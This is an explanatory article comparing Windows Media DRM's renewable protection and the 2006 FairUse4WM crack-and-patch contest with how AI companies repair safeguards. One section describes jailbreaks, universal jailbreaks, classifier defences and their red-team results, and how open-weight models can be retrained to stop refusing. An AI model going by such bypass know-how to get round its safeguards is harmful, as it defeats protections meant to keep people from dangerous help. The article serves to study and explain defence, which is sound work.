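# Protection designed to be broken and updated: Windows Media DRM and AI safeguards

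## Copy protection and AI safeguards: the background

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that restricts the use of a file to what a licence from its owner allows. Microsoft launched Windows Media DRM, its system for music and video, in 1999 and later replaced it with another. The company assumed that people would break the protection, so it made the system renewable, meaning that Microsoft could replace the broken part on customers' computers without changing the rest.

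Companies that offer AI models now face a similar cycle. They add safeguards meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Some users find ways around the safeguards, the companies repair the safeguards, and other users look for new ways around them. Windows Media DRM is a documented case of a company planning for such a cycle and then going through it publicly in 2006 and 2007. It is less clear how far the case applies to AI, because the two kinds of protection operate in different places and guard against different harms.

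### How DRM protects one song

Microsoft's *Overview of Windows Media DRM* divides the process of protecting a song sold as a download into packaging, licensing and reading. In packaging, the seller encrypts the song, scrambling it so that only software with the right key (a short piece of data) can unscramble it. The seller also attaches a header with an identifier for the song and the web address of a page that issues licences. Anyone who has the file can read that address and some descriptive information, but they need the key to play the song.

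The key arrives in the licence, a separate piece of data that works only on the computer or portable device for which the seller issued it. According to Microsoft's *Understanding How Windows Media Rights Manager Works*, the licence also holds rules that can limit the number of plays, set an expiry date, allow or forbid a transfer to a portable player, and require a minimum level of security from the playback device. Because the song and licence are separate, a seller can change the terms without sending the song again. In Microsoft's example of a promotion, a label emails a song to a mailing list with a licence for ten plays, and a listener who then buys the song gets a new licence for unlimited plays. Listeners may pass the file to friends, but each friend needs a licence too.

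Whenever the buyer tries to play the song, burn it to a CD or copy it to a portable player, the playback software on the buyer's computer looks for a licence that permits that action. If it finds one, it uses the key to decrypt the music. If not, it has to obtain one first.

This last phase is the difficult one, because the computer needs the key to play the song but belongs to the buyer, who can examine whatever runs on it. The software therefore has to use the key while hiding it from the computer's owner. In Windows Media DRM, a concealed software component called the "black box" did this. It was also the part Microsoft could replace. Microsoft's *DRM Individualization* describes how a user who agreed to a security upgrade received a version unique to that computer.

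Ordinary encryption doesn't have this problem, because the sender and the recipient both want to keep the message secret. If Alice sends Bob an encrypted letter that neither wants Carol to read, Bob has every reason to guard his key. The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow explained the contrast to Microsoft's researchers in his *Microsoft Research DRM talk* (2004): "In DRM, the attacker is also the recipient." If Alice sells Bob a film, his player must be able to decrypt it, so she has to supply the scrambled film, the method of unscrambling it and the key, and rely on Bob not to find the key. Doctorow, who was arguing against DRM, also claimed that people break DRM systems within minutes or days, and only rarely need months, but he gave no count of systems to support those times. His account of the weakness doesn't depend on them, and Apple, one of the largest sellers of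 protected music, agreed with it. Its chief executive, Steve Jobs, wrote in *Thoughts on Music* (2007) that "There is no theory of protecting content other than keeping secrets", and that even the best cryptography leaves a seller hiding keys on the customer's own equipment.

### Windows Media DRM as a product

The first version was released in April 1999 as Windows Media Rights Manager, part of a larger package of audio and video software. Microsoft (1999) announced it with the backing of more than 20 music sites and independent record labels. Hilary Rosen, who headed the Recording Industry Association of America, welcomed the effort and described online piracy as a threat to the industry's lifeblood. Another supporter, the president of TVT Records, said in the same announcement that the industry was overreacting. Microsoft also listed major labels, including EMI's Capitol, Sony's Columbia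 and Warner's Atlantic, that had chosen Windows Media for promotions and for selling downloadable singles.

Microsoft had to satisfy record companies and film studios more than listeners. *A Closer Look at Windows Media DRM* (2005), a report by the independent analysts Directions on Microsoft, called content owners the main customer. Microsoft hoped that they would come to treat the Windows PC as a home entertainment device and sell valuable material to its users, rather than fight the PC by, for instance, releasing audio CDs that would not play on one. Stronger protection was meant to persuade labels and studios to supply their catalogues, and it gave listeners no direct benefit.

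A new version in 2004 extended the system to rented music on portable players. A rented song has to stop playing when the customer stops paying, but a portable player may spend weeks offline. Microsoft (2004) therefore added support for secure clocks, which let a device enforce an expiry date by itself. It also added support for metering and a way to chain licences so that subscribers with large collections could renew them more easily. Early supporters included AOL, Disney, the music services Napster and MusicNow, and the film services CinemaNow and Movielink.

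The new version made services like Napster To Go possible. *Napster launches portable player-friendly music service* (The Register, 2005) reported that, at the service's launch in February 2005, British subscribers paid £15 a month, compared with £10 for the ordinary subscription, and could copy songs to a portable player without paying extra for each one. The songs became unplayable if the subscription lapsed. Napster had 270,000 subscribers worldwide at the end of 2004. A subscription service had more to lose from broken protection than a shop selling single tracks, because a subscriber who could remove the protection could pay for one month and keep a whole library, while the shop's customers already had the right to keep the songs they bought.

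In February 2007, while Windows Media DRM was still under attack, Microsoft announced its successor, PlayReady, initially for mobile phones and other devices (Microsoft, 2007). PlayReady covered games, ring tones and images as well as music and video, and it was backward compatible with the 2004 version of Windows Media DRM. Microsoft dropped the older system from Windows 10 with an update in 2016, and its manual for programmers, *Windows Media DRM Client Extended APIs*, now directs them to PlayReady. Some of the supporting services lasted longer. According to Microsoft's *Deprecated features*, the company announced in September 2024 that it was deprecating the legacy DRM services used by Windows Media Player, Windows 7 and Windows 8.

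### What happens to one harmful request

When someone asks a commercial chatbot how to make mustard gas, the request goes to the company's servers, where safeguards may apply at several points.

An input classifier can check a request before the model produces anything. A classifier here is a separate model, or a small detector attached to the main model's internal state, that flags or blocks harmful exchanges. If the request gets through, the main model processes it, relying on refusal training to decline harmful requests. This training adjusts the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine its output, so the tendency to refuse is stored in the same place as everything else the model has learned. Refusal training does not reliably remove the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests. If the model starts to answer one anyway, an output classifier can check the text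 and stop the response.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that uses classifiers to screen both requests and answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a list of what to allow and what to block (such as allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas), had Claude generate many example requests and answers from the list, and trained the classifiers on those examples. A later design, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. It also screens all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and sends only the suspicious exchanges to one that uses more.

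A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. This makes it more serious, because a person trying to build a weapon would have a long series of questions and would otherwise need a new trick for each. Testers define "universal" differently. In its first trial, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) requires a success rate above 75% in at least one area of misuse, and its tests found many universal jailbreaks for some leading models and none for others.

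Classifiers can stop many jailbreaks that get past refusal training. Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. With refusal training alone, 86% of the attempts succeeded, and adding classifiers reduced that to 4.4%. However, the test used a fixed set of attempts, which is easier to defend against than people who can see what gets blocked and try something else.

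Anthropic tested an early prototype of its safeguard with 183 participants, who spent more than 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also blocked too many harmless questions (false refusals) and took a lot of computing power to run. Anthropic then opened a more practical version to the public for a week in February 2025. It held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four participants got answers to all eight test questions, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

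Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged that week. The company pointed out that in normal operation it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. The participants also had an automatic grader that scored their results immediately, which a real attacker would not have. So the five days measure how long a single unchanged version lasted under conditions unusually favourable to the attackers.

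### Hosted models and open weights

This monitoring and updating is possible because Claude is a hosted model, meaning it runs on servers its maker controls. Users exchange text with the model but never have a copy of it. The maker can see the traffic and can install a new classifier for every user at once, without anyone having to download anything or agree to an upgrade.

Other developers release open weights. They publish the model's parameters, most of which are called weights, so that anyone can run and alter the model. The download includes the refusal training, since it is part of the parameters, but anyone with the files can train the model further until it stops refusing. A classifier is usually a separate program, and the person running the model can leave it out. The developer may publish a safer version later but cannot recall the copies already in circulation. Much like Alice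 with her film, the developer has handed everything to the person the protection is supposed to restrain. Repair after a break is therefore possible mainly for hosted models.

### Repair as the measure of a protection

Neither industry expects its protections to be unbreakable. David Caulton, a Microsoft product manager, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, "We don't believe any possible DRM system is actually invulnerable." Anthropic wrote in 2025 that, to its knowledge, no AI model of the relevant type in commercial use was fully robust against jailbreaks. If any protection can be broken, the time until the first break matters less than the exposure window, which is the time from a working break until its repair takes effect.

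Apple's contracts with the four largest music companies gave it a small number of weeks to repair any break in FairPlay, the DRM system on songs from its iTunes Store. If Apple missed that deadline, the companies could withdraw their entire catalogues from the store. Jobs acknowledged "a few breaches" but reported that Apple had repaired every one in time.

In the same letter, Jobs doubted that the effort achieved much against piracy. By his figures, online stores sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs in 2006, while the music companies sold more than 20 billion on CDs without protection. He had a motive for saying so, since critics in Europe were pressing Apple to open up FairPlay and he wanted them to press the music companies instead. Still, the comparison shows that quick repairs can do little against piracy. Apple's were quick enough to keep the music companies in the store, but they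 could not stop copying from CDs. A repair also cannot undo what happened before it. A song already stripped of its protection stays that way, and a company cannot take back a dangerous answer its model has already given. If people are going to break a protection, can its maker repair it fast enough for the protection to be worth having?

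## Why and how Microsoft made the broken part replaceable

Microsoft was planning for repairs within a year of launching its DRM system. In March 2000, three Microsoft inventors applied for a patent on a method of making new black boxes and sending them to customers' computers. Their application built on a March 1999 application for the whole system, filed a few weeks before the launch. The US patent office granted the 2000 application in January 2008 as patent 7,319,759.

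### Age as a warning sign

In *Producing a new black box for a digital rights management (DRM) system*, Peinado, Venkatesan and Davis (2008) assumed that "no system and no software device is in fact totally secure". They reasoned that attackers are less likely to have broken a black box that the customer obtained or updated recently. A licence server, the seller's computer that issues licences, should therefore check how current a black box is before sending it the key to a song, and refuse if the black box is too old.

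They said a black box might count as "current", for example, if it was less than one month old or if it had been used for fewer than 200 decryptions. Each seller could choose its own test and vary it by file or by type of licence, so a studio might require a newer black box for a new film than for an old one.

Under a one-month rule, Microsoft would replace black boxes whether or not it knew of a break. People who break a protection don't always announce it, and a monthly replacement could stop a secret break as well as a public one, as long as the new black box differed enough from the old one to defeat the attacker again. But monthly replacements would mostly inconvenience customers who had done nothing wrong.

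The inventors were equally pessimistic about another secret in the system. In one version of their design, the seller computes the key for each song from an identifier that anyone can read in the file and a secret number called the seed:

key = f(key identifier, seed)

The licence server has the formula f and the seed, so it can recompute a song's key whenever a customer buys a licence. Anyone who knew the formula and discovered the seed could do the same for every song packaged with that seed. Peinado and colleagues wrote that sellers must expect someone to discover the seed. They proposed changing it often, perhaps weekly or even daily, so that each discovery would expose only the songs packaged with that seed.

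Microsoft gave the same reasoning publicly in August 2006, when it needed to repair the protection after a removal tool had appeared online. *Microsoft's DRM Lock a Bit Rusty* quoted an emailed statement from senior product manager Marcus Matthias, who wrote that Microsoft "has long stated that no DRM system is impervious to circumvention" and had designed Windows Media DRM to be renewable for that reason. He added that the company's content partners were well aware of this. The patent application predates his statement by more than six years, so Microsoft did not come up with this reasoning to excuse the break.

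### Why one leaked copy can be enough

Marcus Peinado, the first inventor on the patent, also co-wrote a paper on how little a repair might achieve. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England et al., 2002) uses "darknet" to mean all the networks and technologies that people use to share digital files, from copied CDs to file-sharing programs. (The word now usually means hidden parts of the internet.) All four authors worked at Microsoft, but they note in a footnote that the opinions are their own and not necessarily the company's.

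Their argument rests on three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed file in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy a file if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

The first assumption allows for two kinds of leak. An expert may break the protection, or someone may get the file before anyone has protected it. Unprotected CDs made the second kind easy for music.

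Once a file has leaked, people need no skill to pass it on. Suppose one buyer in a million can strip the protection from a song and gives the result to two people, who each give it to two more, and so on. The twentieth round alone produces 2^20 copies, slightly more than a million. Real sharing is much less regular, but protection that stops 999,999 buyers out of a million can still fail this way.

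Biddle and colleagues thought DRM could be useful, depending on how fast files spread. Even a sophisticated system would be ineffective if everyone interested in a file could get it instantly from the darknet. But a poor system would work well if people shared files only within small, isolated groups, because each group would need its own expert to break it. The networks of 2002 lay between these extremes, and the researchers called for measurements of how quickly files moved through them.

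They also considered legal action the most powerful challenge to file sharing. It had closed central music servers and effectively shut down the original Napster, a free file-sharing service with a searchable central index. They suggested that the details of a DRM system's design might matter less than whether file sharers still had a global index to search.

The darknet can carry songs and also tools for breaking protection. These tools do the most damage when a system is "break once, break everywhere", meaning that what someone learns by breaking one copy works on the others. Biddle and colleagues believed that most commercial DRM systems had this weakness. Their example was the scrambling system on DVDs. The code that defeated it spread across websites and newsgroups and appeared on T-shirts, although in principle US law made developing such code a crime.

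They described renewability as a feature of existing DRM systems, but had little evidence of how well it worked. The systems typically protected files for months or years, but most of those files had attracted little interest and were also available without protection. DVDs did hold valuable films, and people broke their protection very soon after home computers and networks could handle video.

Biddle and colleagues were more certain that some protections would be impossible to renew. Some proposals at the time would have made computers and players look for hidden marks in copied files. Biddle and colleagues predicted that detectors built into hardware would be ineffective within days, while customers would expect to keep the equipment for years. Microsoft's black box was software, so it at least avoided this problem.

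If the first assumption is right, renewal can't stop a popular song from leaking, because a new black box has no effect on a copy already stripped of its protection. Renewal can still stop customers who would use a tool to strip their own collections but wouldn't look for pirated copies. It can also protect files that nobody has stripped yet and reassure the companies that supply them.

Repairs also have a commercial cost. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that a song with secure DRM is less attractive than a free copy without it, so stronger protection may discourage people from buying legally. Security upgrades make the legal version even less attractive, because people with the free copy never have to install them.

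### How the patent's black box server makes a replacement

In the patent, the black box uses a pair of linked keys. Anyone may have the public key, which locks data. Only the private key, which the black box keeps hidden, can unlock that data.

When a customer asks for a licence, the computer sends the licence server its black box's public key and version number, a digital certificate authenticating the black box, and identifiers for the song. The server checks that nobody has altered the certificate, then checks the version number. If the black box is too old, the server won't issue the licence until the customer upgrades. Otherwise, the server encrypts the song's key with the public key, so that only a black box with the matching private key can decrypt it, and sends it in the licence.

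A computer with an outdated black box gets a new one from a separate black box server. The process runs as follows:

1. The computer sends its old key file, which contains the keys from its earlier black boxes, together with an identifier for its hardware.
2. The server takes a master copy of the black box program and rearranges its code using random settings. The new program does the same job as every other black box, but its internal steps follow a different route.
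3. The server puts a new pair of keys and all the old ones into a new key file, and encrypts them.
4. It hides the secret that unlocks this file inside the new program, preferably in different places for each customer.
5. It adds the hardware identifier to the key file, so that the black box will refuse to work if someone moves it to another computer.
6. It signs the program and sends it to the customer with the key file.

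The rearrangement adapts an ordinary programming tool, the code optimizer, which reorganizes a program to run better without changing what it does. The black box server runs an optimizer many times with random settings to produce many programs that behave identically but have different internal layouts. Working out the layout of one program to find its secret should then not help anyone find the secret of another.

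The black box needs the old keys because the song key in each licence can be opened only with the private key that was in use when the seller issued the licence. Without the old keys, an upgrade would make the customer's existing purchases unplayable.

Recovering those old keys was difficult because the secret that unlocks the old key file is inside the old black box, which is designed to hide it from everyone. The computer could send the whole black box back to the server, but that would be cumbersome. Microsoft could keep a database of every secret it had issued, but the database would become very large and would itself be a security risk. The inventors preferred to put the secret in the key file, locked with another key that only the black box server has, so that the customer's computer stores the secret but can't read it.

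Producing a different program for every customer takes time, so they suggested making a stock of randomized programs in advance. They also suggested giving the same program to a small number of customers, between 2 and 100. They expected this to reduce security little, if at all, because two users chosen at random would almost never have the same program.

Tying a black box to hardware also causes trouble for honest customers who buy a new computer or change parts of an old one. The proposed remedy was to save a copy of the key file, which the server could later tie to the new hardware during an upgrade. Microsoft did offer a service for backing up and restoring licences, but limited how many computers a customer could restore them to.

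### Uniqueness and replacement as separate defences

Making every black box unique limits how many computers a break affects, and replacing black boxes limits how long the break lasts. Microsoft needed both because each measure can partly compensate for the other's weakness.

If a million computers each had a unique black box that nobody could replace, an attacker who found the secret in one would break only that computer, but would break it permanently. Its owner could then remove the protection from every song licensed to it, including songs released years later, and share them. By the Darknet paper's reasoning, one such computer might be enough to leak a whole catalogue.

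If a million black boxes are identical, a tool that breaks one breaks them all, and anyone with a copy of the tool can use it. Microsoft can end this by distributing a new version, but until it does, the protection has failed everywhere.

With both defences, an attacker who breaks a black box should defeat the protection on only one computer, for a limited time. That depends on the black boxes differing in ways that matter to the attacker. They all come from the same master copy and do the same job, so a weakness in the master could survive the rearrangement, and a method that exploited it would work on many computers. Microsoft would then have to rely on replacing the black boxes, as it did when the 2006 tool appeared.

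A weakness in the master also makes replacement harder. If the attacker has found the secret in one black box, a server can automatically produce a new arrangement of the same code with new keys, and that may be enough. But if the master itself is weak, Microsoft's engineers have to understand the problem, rewrite the code and test it before the server can send anything better. The patent's monthly replacement would not speed up that work.

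### What Microsoft shipped

Companies don't build everything they patent. Microsoft's *Windows Media DRM Individualization Best Practices* (2004), a guide for programmers, describes the system customers had by December 2004.

Individualization gave each computer a unique DRM component, as the patent described. A new installation came with a standard component, the same on every computer, which generated its own pair of keys when it first ran. Individualization replaced it with one tied to that computer. Microsoft's guide describes a different file for each computer, not the patent's alternative of up to 100 customers sharing one. According to Microsoft's *Requiring Individualized Players*, the purpose was that an attack "should affect only one computer".

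To ensure that a component was recent enough, sellers required a minimum security version, a four-part number such as 2.4.0.1. This test was simpler than the one in the patent, since Microsoft's guide has no limit on age or number of decryptions. An odd last part, as in 2.4.0.1, means the component is individualized, while 2.3.0.0 is a standard component.

Microsoft numbered the standard and individualized components separately, which could be confusing. For the Windows Media 9 Series, it listed version 2.3 for the standard component and 2.2 for the individualized one, so the less secure component had the higher number. A file that specified a minimum version would not play with a standard component, whatever its number.

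A version number doesn't expire as a one-month-old black box would. It remains acceptable until Microsoft releases a newer one and sellers start requiring it. Microsoft made such changes infrequently. *WMRMHeader.IndividualizedVersion* lists individualized version 2.2 for both Windows Media 7 and the 9 Series, then 2.4 for version 10 and 2.7 for Windows Vista, with a few beta versions in between. Microsoft's *Issuing Licenses Based on Client Version and Individualization Information* told sellers that the company released updates "on an ongoing basis" to address problems and possible breaches, though judging by the version numbers, it did not do so every month.

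Microsoft's guide gives a practical limit of 20 individualizations for each DRM 10 component, after which further attempts fail. With monthly updates, a customer would have reached that limit in less than two years.

An upgrade was about 250 kilobytes. It took more than a minute to download over a dial-up modem and a few seconds to install. It could fail for reasons unrelated to piracy, such as a wrongly set clock or an office network that blocked secure connections, so Microsoft told programmers to let users retry.

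Sellers could check the version both when a customer opened a file and when the customer asked for a licence. The DRM component on the customer's computer carried out the first check, using a minimum version in the file's header. For the second, Microsoft's *Detecting Client Versions and Capabilities* recommends a method that gives the licence server the customer's version in digitally signed form, so that nobody can alter it on the way. Microsoft also offered a check during licence creation, in case someone had tampered with the request.

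A licence server could turn a customer away but couldn't install the upgrade. Instead, it could send the customer to a Microsoft website that played a file containing one second of silence. The file required the latest version, so playing it on an outdated computer started the upgrade. In its guide, Microsoft warned that users should not mistake the silence for an error. It also suggested that sellers put a similar dummy file on their own pages.

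Microsoft's *Handling Individualization Events* explains that, for privacy reasons, users must also give permission before anyone installs a security upgrade on their computer. Windows Media Player 10 showed the message "A security upgrade is required to play this file" and asked whether they wanted to download the upgrade. Other companies' players had to show a similar message and offer a way to decline.

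Customers who declined the upgrade could not play that file, but their existing component still worked with their earlier purchases. They therefore upgraded only when they wanted something that required it, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with security. The metering and chained licences that Microsoft introduced with version 10 also required a new component, so a subscription service that used those features moved its customers to newer protection as well.

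### A file that requires version 2.8

Suppose a shop sells a song whose header requires version 2.8, one step beyond the last version in Microsoft's table, and the customer's computer has version 2.4.0.1.

The header includes only the first two parts of the version number. Microsoft's *DRM_IndividualizedVersion* gives the format as text, so the file itself contains the characters "2.8". A common way for software to compare such versions is to convert each into a whole number, multiplying the first part by 256 and adding the second:

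- Version 2.8 becomes 2 × 256 + 8 = 520.
- Version 2.4 becomes 2 × 256 + 4 = 516.

Since 516 is less than 520, the customer's component is too old. Programmers use 256 because one byte of memory can hold any number from 0 to 255, which leaves room for the second part. The conversion also gives version 2.10 a higher value, 522, than version 2.8, which came two steps earlier, whereas comparing them as decimals would make 2.10 the smaller number.

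When the customer opens the song, the DRM component finds that its version is too low and notifies the player, which asks for permission to upgrade. If the customer agrees, the component connects to Microsoft's individualization service, then downloads and installs version 2.8.0.1.

The customer can't hear the song yet because the computer has no licence for it, so the player requests one from the shop. The licence server checks the new version, accepts it and sends the licence, and the song plays. Songs the customer bought with version 2.4 still play, because the upgrade preserves access to older licences.

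If a customer refused the upgrade, the process stopped at the first check. The customer, who might already have paid, was left with a song that wouldn't play and a message about security. Shops therefore had to do much of the work of a repair, explaining it to people who had never heard of the break.

### Revocation and the sellers' duties

Microsoft could also block a component without replacing it. Other companies wrote many of the players that used its DRM, any of which an attacker might compromise. In a table of obligations for protected films and television programmes, Microsoft reserved the power to revoke a compromised player's certificate, the digital document that identifies it as trustworthy. Sellers would periodically download a list of revoked players from Microsoft and include it in every licence they issued. Players would read the licence so that only uncompromised products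 could play the file.

Because Microsoft put the revocation list in licences, customers could receive it without a separate download. Microsoft's *3.2.5.2 DRM Version 7 Server Message Processing Events and Sequencing Rules*, a technical specification, requires a licence server to send its latest revocation data whenever the customer's computer reports an older version. The server must also check that the computer's certificate is on a list of certificates Microsoft has not revoked, and refuse a licence if it isn't. So a customer who postponed an upgrade could still receive newer revocation data with each new licence.

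Microsoft's toolkit for version 11 could combine revocation with renewal. *Automated Component Revocation and Renewal* describes how a player compares the version of the revocation data named in the licence with the version on the computer, and fetches newer data if necessary. The player then looks for revoked components and, if it finds any, sends the user to a web page with a replacement. Microsoft warned that renewal would be impossible in some situations. An honest customer could then lose access to protected files because someone else had broken the same component.

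If the security component itself failed, Microsoft would coordinate a "security fix plan" with studios, broadcasters and player makers. It would generate new individualized components and tell the companies to raise the minimum version in their file headers. Customers would then have to visit a Microsoft website to upgrade. Companies that issued licences had agreed to carry out the plan as a condition of using Microsoft's software.

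If the fix plan had left the decision to sellers, some might have waited. The minimum version was an optional setting, and Microsoft acknowledged in its documentation that a lower minimum made a file playable on more computers without an upgrade. Elsewhere it recommended enforcing the latest version. A seller that followed this advice would have to deal with confused customers, while record companies and studios got most of the benefit.

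Even if every seller complied at once, the repair would not protect every file. A higher minimum in the header applies only to files that sellers package from then on. A licence server can require the new version for older files too, but only when a customer asks for a new licence. Rented songs need new licences regularly, so a subscription service could soon make its customers upgrade. But a song bought outright, with a low minimum in its header and a permanent licence already on the computer, would remain exposed until the customer upgraded for some other reason.

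## The contest over FairUse4WM, 2006 to 2007

An early test of renewability came in October 2001, when a programmer calling himself Beale Screamer released software that removed the protection from files encoded with version 2 of Microsoft's DRM. According to Stereophile's *Microsoft's Copy Protection Cracked*, Microsoft admitted the break on 19 October and spent much of that day reassuring music companies. Jonathan Usher, a product manager, said Microsoft had anticipated such hacks and "designed renewability into the system".

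Microsoft also played down the damage. Out-Law News' *Microsoft’s copyright protection software is cracked* reported that the software worked only on the newest version of the DRM, which sellers had used for a fairly small amount of content, and only for people who already had a licence for the song. An early estimate of its use fits that account. *Hackers bypass Microsoft copy protection* (Goodwins, 2001) relayed a newspaper story about people in Hong Kong who used the software on films, games and music videos from a broadband service. A local observer estimated that there were fewer than 500 of them, and they had to be subscribers to get the files. Beale Screamer expected Microsoft to make his program useless, and he published its source code so that others could adapt it.

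By 2006 Microsoft had more to lose if Windows Media DRM was broken. Napster, Yahoo and MTV's Urge were using it to rent out large music catalogues, and several companies were using it to sell films.

### The first tool and the August patch

On 19 August 2006 a programmer known only as Viodentia posted a tool called FairUse4WM on a message board, and other websites quickly copied it. *Microsoft To Issue Fix For DRM Stripper App* (Hachman, 2006) reported that testers at two computer magazines had confirmed that the tool worked on current files. It also described FairUse4WM as an extension of an earlier program that people had used against version 10 of the DRM since January 2005, so some files may have been exposed long before August.

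Viodentia told Engadget (2006), a technology news site, that the first success took about two weeks of spare time and that turning it into a tool for general use took a couple of months. Viodentia claimed to be the only developer, lived somewhere the subscription services didn't operate, and cited the challenge of competing with the industry leader as the motive.

Engadget reported on the tool on 25 August. Three days later, Microsoft emailed the companies that licensed its DRM to announce that it had released an updated black box that day. Engadget's *Microsoft already on their way to patching FairUse4WM* (2006) reprinted the email, in which Microsoft cited the site's earlier report as the reason for the update. Microsoft had produced the repair within nine days of the tool's release.

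But Microsoft had left the security version unchanged to save time, so licence servers couldn't tell a repaired black box from a vulnerable one. To tell them apart, a seller had to run code on the customer's computer that read a more detailed build number. A service with its own player software could perhaps do this. An earlier update had let sellers check each computer before issuing a licence, according to Microsoft's *Update for Windows Media Digital Rights Management-enabled players (891122)*.

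The August patch also did not cover players built with Microsoft's older 9 Series programming toolkit, or people running Windows XP Media Center Edition 2005 with an add-on called Update Rollup 2. Microsoft had no update for them yet. Media Center was the edition of Windows designed for home entertainment, so the film studios had particular reason to care about its users.

It is unclear how many other computers received the patch. On 30 August, *Microsoft's DRM Lock a Bit Rusty* reported that the update was not yet available to Windows users. InformationWeek quoted Marcus Matthias, the senior product manager, as saying that Microsoft was still working with its partners to deploy it. He gave no date. These reports could both be consistent with the email, because Microsoft had released a new black box but most customers had no reason to install it until a seller or a player prompted them.

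Even an attentive customer could find it hard to tell how Microsoft was delivering the patch. In *How Is The FairUse4WM Patch Being Delivered?*, Derek Slater (2006) checked the updates that had reached his Windows XP computer that week in mid-September. None seemed to concern Windows Media, and the music service Rhapsody hadn't sent him an update either. He asked his readers whether anyone knew.

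### Version 1.2 and the suspension at BSkyB

Viodentia defeated the August patch in about five days. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Microsoft and FairUse4WM*, an essay posted on Thursday 7 September, that version 1.2 of the tool had appeared "Saturday", which would be 2 September. The new version also worked on some older and newer files that the original had not covered.

Microsoft emailed its licensees again on 7 September, promising another update and describing "teams working around the clock" on it. This update would also raise the security version, making it easier to detect remotely. Engadget printed the email in *Microsoft now patching for FairUse4WM 1.2* (2006).

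By 9 September, the British broadcaster BSkyB had suspended films on its download service, Sky by Broadband. *Sky Suspends Broadband Movies* (MarkJ, 2006) quoted a statement in which Sky called this a precaution, taken after Microsoft said it was working on an update. *Microsoft Windows Media copy protection broken* (informitv, 2006) reproduced the message to customers, which apologised for the loss of "all movies and some sports content" during "an essential update" to the security system. Sky gave no date for restoring the content.

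The break interrupted service for Sky's customers, including those who had never heard of FairUse4WM. Other services stayed open. Bill Pence, Napster's chief technical officer, praised the system's renewability and expected to add the updates "with minimal impact on users". Napster was renting music at the time and could not easily have shut down its catalogue while it waited for Microsoft's updates.

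### Dating the September patch

On 9 September, Schneier added a note to his essay saying that Microsoft had released its patch for version 1.2 two days earlier. He may have mistaken the promise in the 7 September email for a release. *Microsoft protecting its media* (Gillespie, 2006), a newspaper story that another site reposted on 17 September, quoted Matthias as saying that Microsoft was still "actively working on an update" and reported that he couldn't estimate when it would be ready.

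Microsoft gave the release date as 19 September in a third email to licensees, which appeared in Engadget's *Microsoft claims successful patch against FairUse4WM 1.2* (2006). AskWoody's *Microsoft vs Viodentia* gives a third date, 23 September, and Ryan Block's *Viodentia responds to Microsoft, releases FairUse4WM 1.3* (2006) describes the update as "dated 9/23" while referring to the same email. Microsoft probably sent the email on the 23rd. Its own release date, the 19th, is the best supported of the three, and it means that version 1.2 had gone unpatched for 17 days.

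The September patch corrected the main fault of the previous one by raising the security version to 2.8. Microsoft said its partners had told it how important this was, and it gave them a way to check the version from a licence server.

But the same two groups still had no update. A seller that insisted on version 2.8 would turn away honest customers who used Media Center or a player built with the older toolkit, but if it made an exception for them, the protection on whatever it sold them would remain broken. Microsoft suggested encouraging Media Center users to install a test version of Windows Media Player 11, which could accept the new black box. Sellers would then be asking paying customers to install unfinished software to fix a problem they didn't have.

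### Version 1.3 and what stopped it

On 26 September Microsoft did not promise that its latest update would hold, but it hoped not to need a third, according to *Microsoft sues over source code theft* (Borland, 2006). Borland also noted the crack's "unusual longevity", since Microsoft had repaired earlier breaks quickly. Matthias objected to descriptions of the affair as a game of cat and mouse.

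Viodentia released version 1.3 the next day, breaking the September patch after eight days. AskWoody dates the release to 27 September, and Block reported it that day. Schneier (2006), in *FairUse4WM News*, wrote on 28 September that it broke Microsoft's latest patch.

Schneier saw the contest as "a sequence of crack, fix, re-crack, re-fix", because he thought DRM depends on tricks that someone can always undo. He thought this differed from the usual search for software bugs, where a researcher finds a flaw and the company fixes it. Two days before releasing version 1.3, Viodentia had similarly said that Microsoft could patch around each new release, that Viodentia could get around each patch, and that neither side had a "nuclear option".

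BetaNews' July 2007 report *Windows Media DRM Cracked, Again* seems to contradict this sequence. It described two patches from Microsoft, after which the company "was seemingly able to stop further cracks from emerging", but left out version 1.3. Three sources from the time describe that version's release, and two of them state that it defeated the September patch, so BetaNews was wrong if it meant that this patch held until 2007.

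BetaNews was closer to the truth about the months that followed. In November 2006 Engadget published *Microsoft's war waged with FairUse4WM*, a legal analysis by three contributors to a Columbia University law review, McMillan, Sharpe and Adler (2006). An Engadget editor added a note citing "scattered reports" that the finished version of Windows Media Player 11 stopped version 1.3 of FairUse4WM. Microsoft had released that player by about 1 November, when kurtsh (2006), a blogger who worked at the company, explained what users needed to run it. If the reports were right, version 1.3 had worked against the newest available software for about 35 days.

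According to the editor's note, however, version 1.3 still worked for people who kept Windows Media Player 10, and someone other than Viodentia had apparently already got past the protection in Player 11. The note doesn't name that person or say whether anyone else could obtain the method. Still, no widely reported tool for the new black box seems to have appeared until the following July, which would explain why BetaNews later described the period as a success for Microsoft.

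### The search for Viodentia

Meanwhile, Microsoft was trying to identify FairUse4WM's developers. On 22 September 2006, three days after releasing its second patch, it sued "John Does 1-10", a placeholder American courts use for unidentified defendants, in federal court in Seattle. It sought a permanent injunction and more than $75,000 in damages, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft Sues FairUse4WM Developers*.

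Microsoft alleged that FairUse4WM contained its copyrighted code. Bonnie MacNaughton, a senior Microsoft attorney, told Borland that someone had stolen the code and used it to create the tool, and that this gave Viodentia an advantage over other hackers. Microsoft believed this explained how Viodentia had got around the August patch so quickly. The company declined to speculate about how the alleged theft had happened. Viodentia told Block that the tool used no Microsoft source code and called the lawsuit a "fishing expedition" for identity information. No court ruled on the dispute.

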